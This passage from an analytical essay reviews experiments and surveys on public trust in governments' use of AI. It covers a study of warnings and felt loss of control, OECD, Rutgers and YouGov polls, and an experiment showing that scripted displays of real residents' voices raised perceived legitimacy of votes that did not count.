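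Without a warning, the AI texts raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but they also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.50. When people read a warning, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of losing control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 66% and 71% of these people wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which efficient AI wins public support, governments use more of it, and people then notice what they can no longer check or reverse. The experiment makes this sequence plausible but cannot show it, because it compared people who read different texts on the same day. The gain in trust may also come partly from how the questions were worded. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who have just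 read that AI makes government more efficient are likely to say yes.

The warnings had a large effect, but no version of the experiment described a remedy, so it cannot show whether a right of appeal, or enough trained staff to take over from the system, would restore people's sense of control. The experiment also did not compare the warnings about AI with equally pointed warnings about slow or prejudiced officials.

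### Recent surveys

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across OECD member countries. People were more confident that governments' use of AI would improve services (43%) or cut costs (42%) than that it would be fair (35%) or transparent (34%). Only 37% expected humans to keep the final say in critical areas, and 35% were not confident about any of the six good outcomes listed. The OECD warns against treating these answers as informed, stable opinions, because many people know little about AI. Only 32% thought a government would be likely to adopt proposals from an ordinary consultation, so AI would often be added to a process that people already doubted.

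Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as parole, loans or hiring. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. This gives some support to those who would limit AI to advice, but between 45% and 54% of respondents did not want AI used in these decisions at all.

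Confidence in AI also seems to depend on politics. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall figure stayed at 46%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, so some people may be judging who is in charge of AI more than the technology itself. If control of the town's council changed, confidence in its digest might change in the same way, even if the software stayed the same.

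Other surveys found similar caution. In a spring poll of 1,099 American citizens by YouGov (2026), 23% had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it to make unbiased ones. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of British adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it.

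These answers concern AI in general, public services, or decisions about individuals. A resident who would never let AI decide on parole might be happy to let it sort comments about a library, but might feel differently if the library were chosen over the flood barrier.

### Trust in votes that did not count

Fulay and colleagues' experiment shows most clearly why acceptance is poor evidence of control. The researchers had scripted the results, so they had to make the group shown to participants match them. They weighted each interviewee's profile, keeping the weights as equal as possible while moving the group's average predicted support towards 25 or 75 out of 100, and then drew a sample using those weights. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a group with average support of 41 and were told that the proposal had failed, while opponents saw a group with average support of 63 and were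 told that it had passed.

The voices were real, but nobody's vote could change the result. People who saw the display still agreed more strongly with the statement "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process", by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. In later interviews, some participants said they had suspected that the percentages were not real. One of them dropped the suspicion after hearing their own recording in the display, although the researchers had chosen the sample to fit the result.

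The researchers had a good reason for this, since they wanted to study how everyone reacted to losing. But a council could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had already made, without inventing anything, by choosing which real residents to feature. Residents who dislike AI, meanwhile, might reject a digest even if they had been free to rewrite its instructions. Perceived legitimacy, whether high or low, therefore cannot show whether a process is legitimate.

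The stakes were also very low. Participants earned $10 an hour, and no one's wages depended on the result. People might examine a decision much more critically if it left their home at risk of flooding. They might also comply only because the law required them to, and researchers surveying them could mistake that compliance for consent.

A better test would vary people's real influence separately from the display. Several towns could each let residents allocate a small budget. In half the towns the vote would be binding, and in the other half the council could ignore it. Half of each group would see the display, and everyone could check the ballots and read the rules. Researchers could record whether the losers appealed and whether they took part again the next year. If the display raised trust just as much where the council could ignore the vote, it would be making people feel better about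 a process they did not control, whereas if it raised trust mainly where the vote was binding, it would be helping them recognise power they had.
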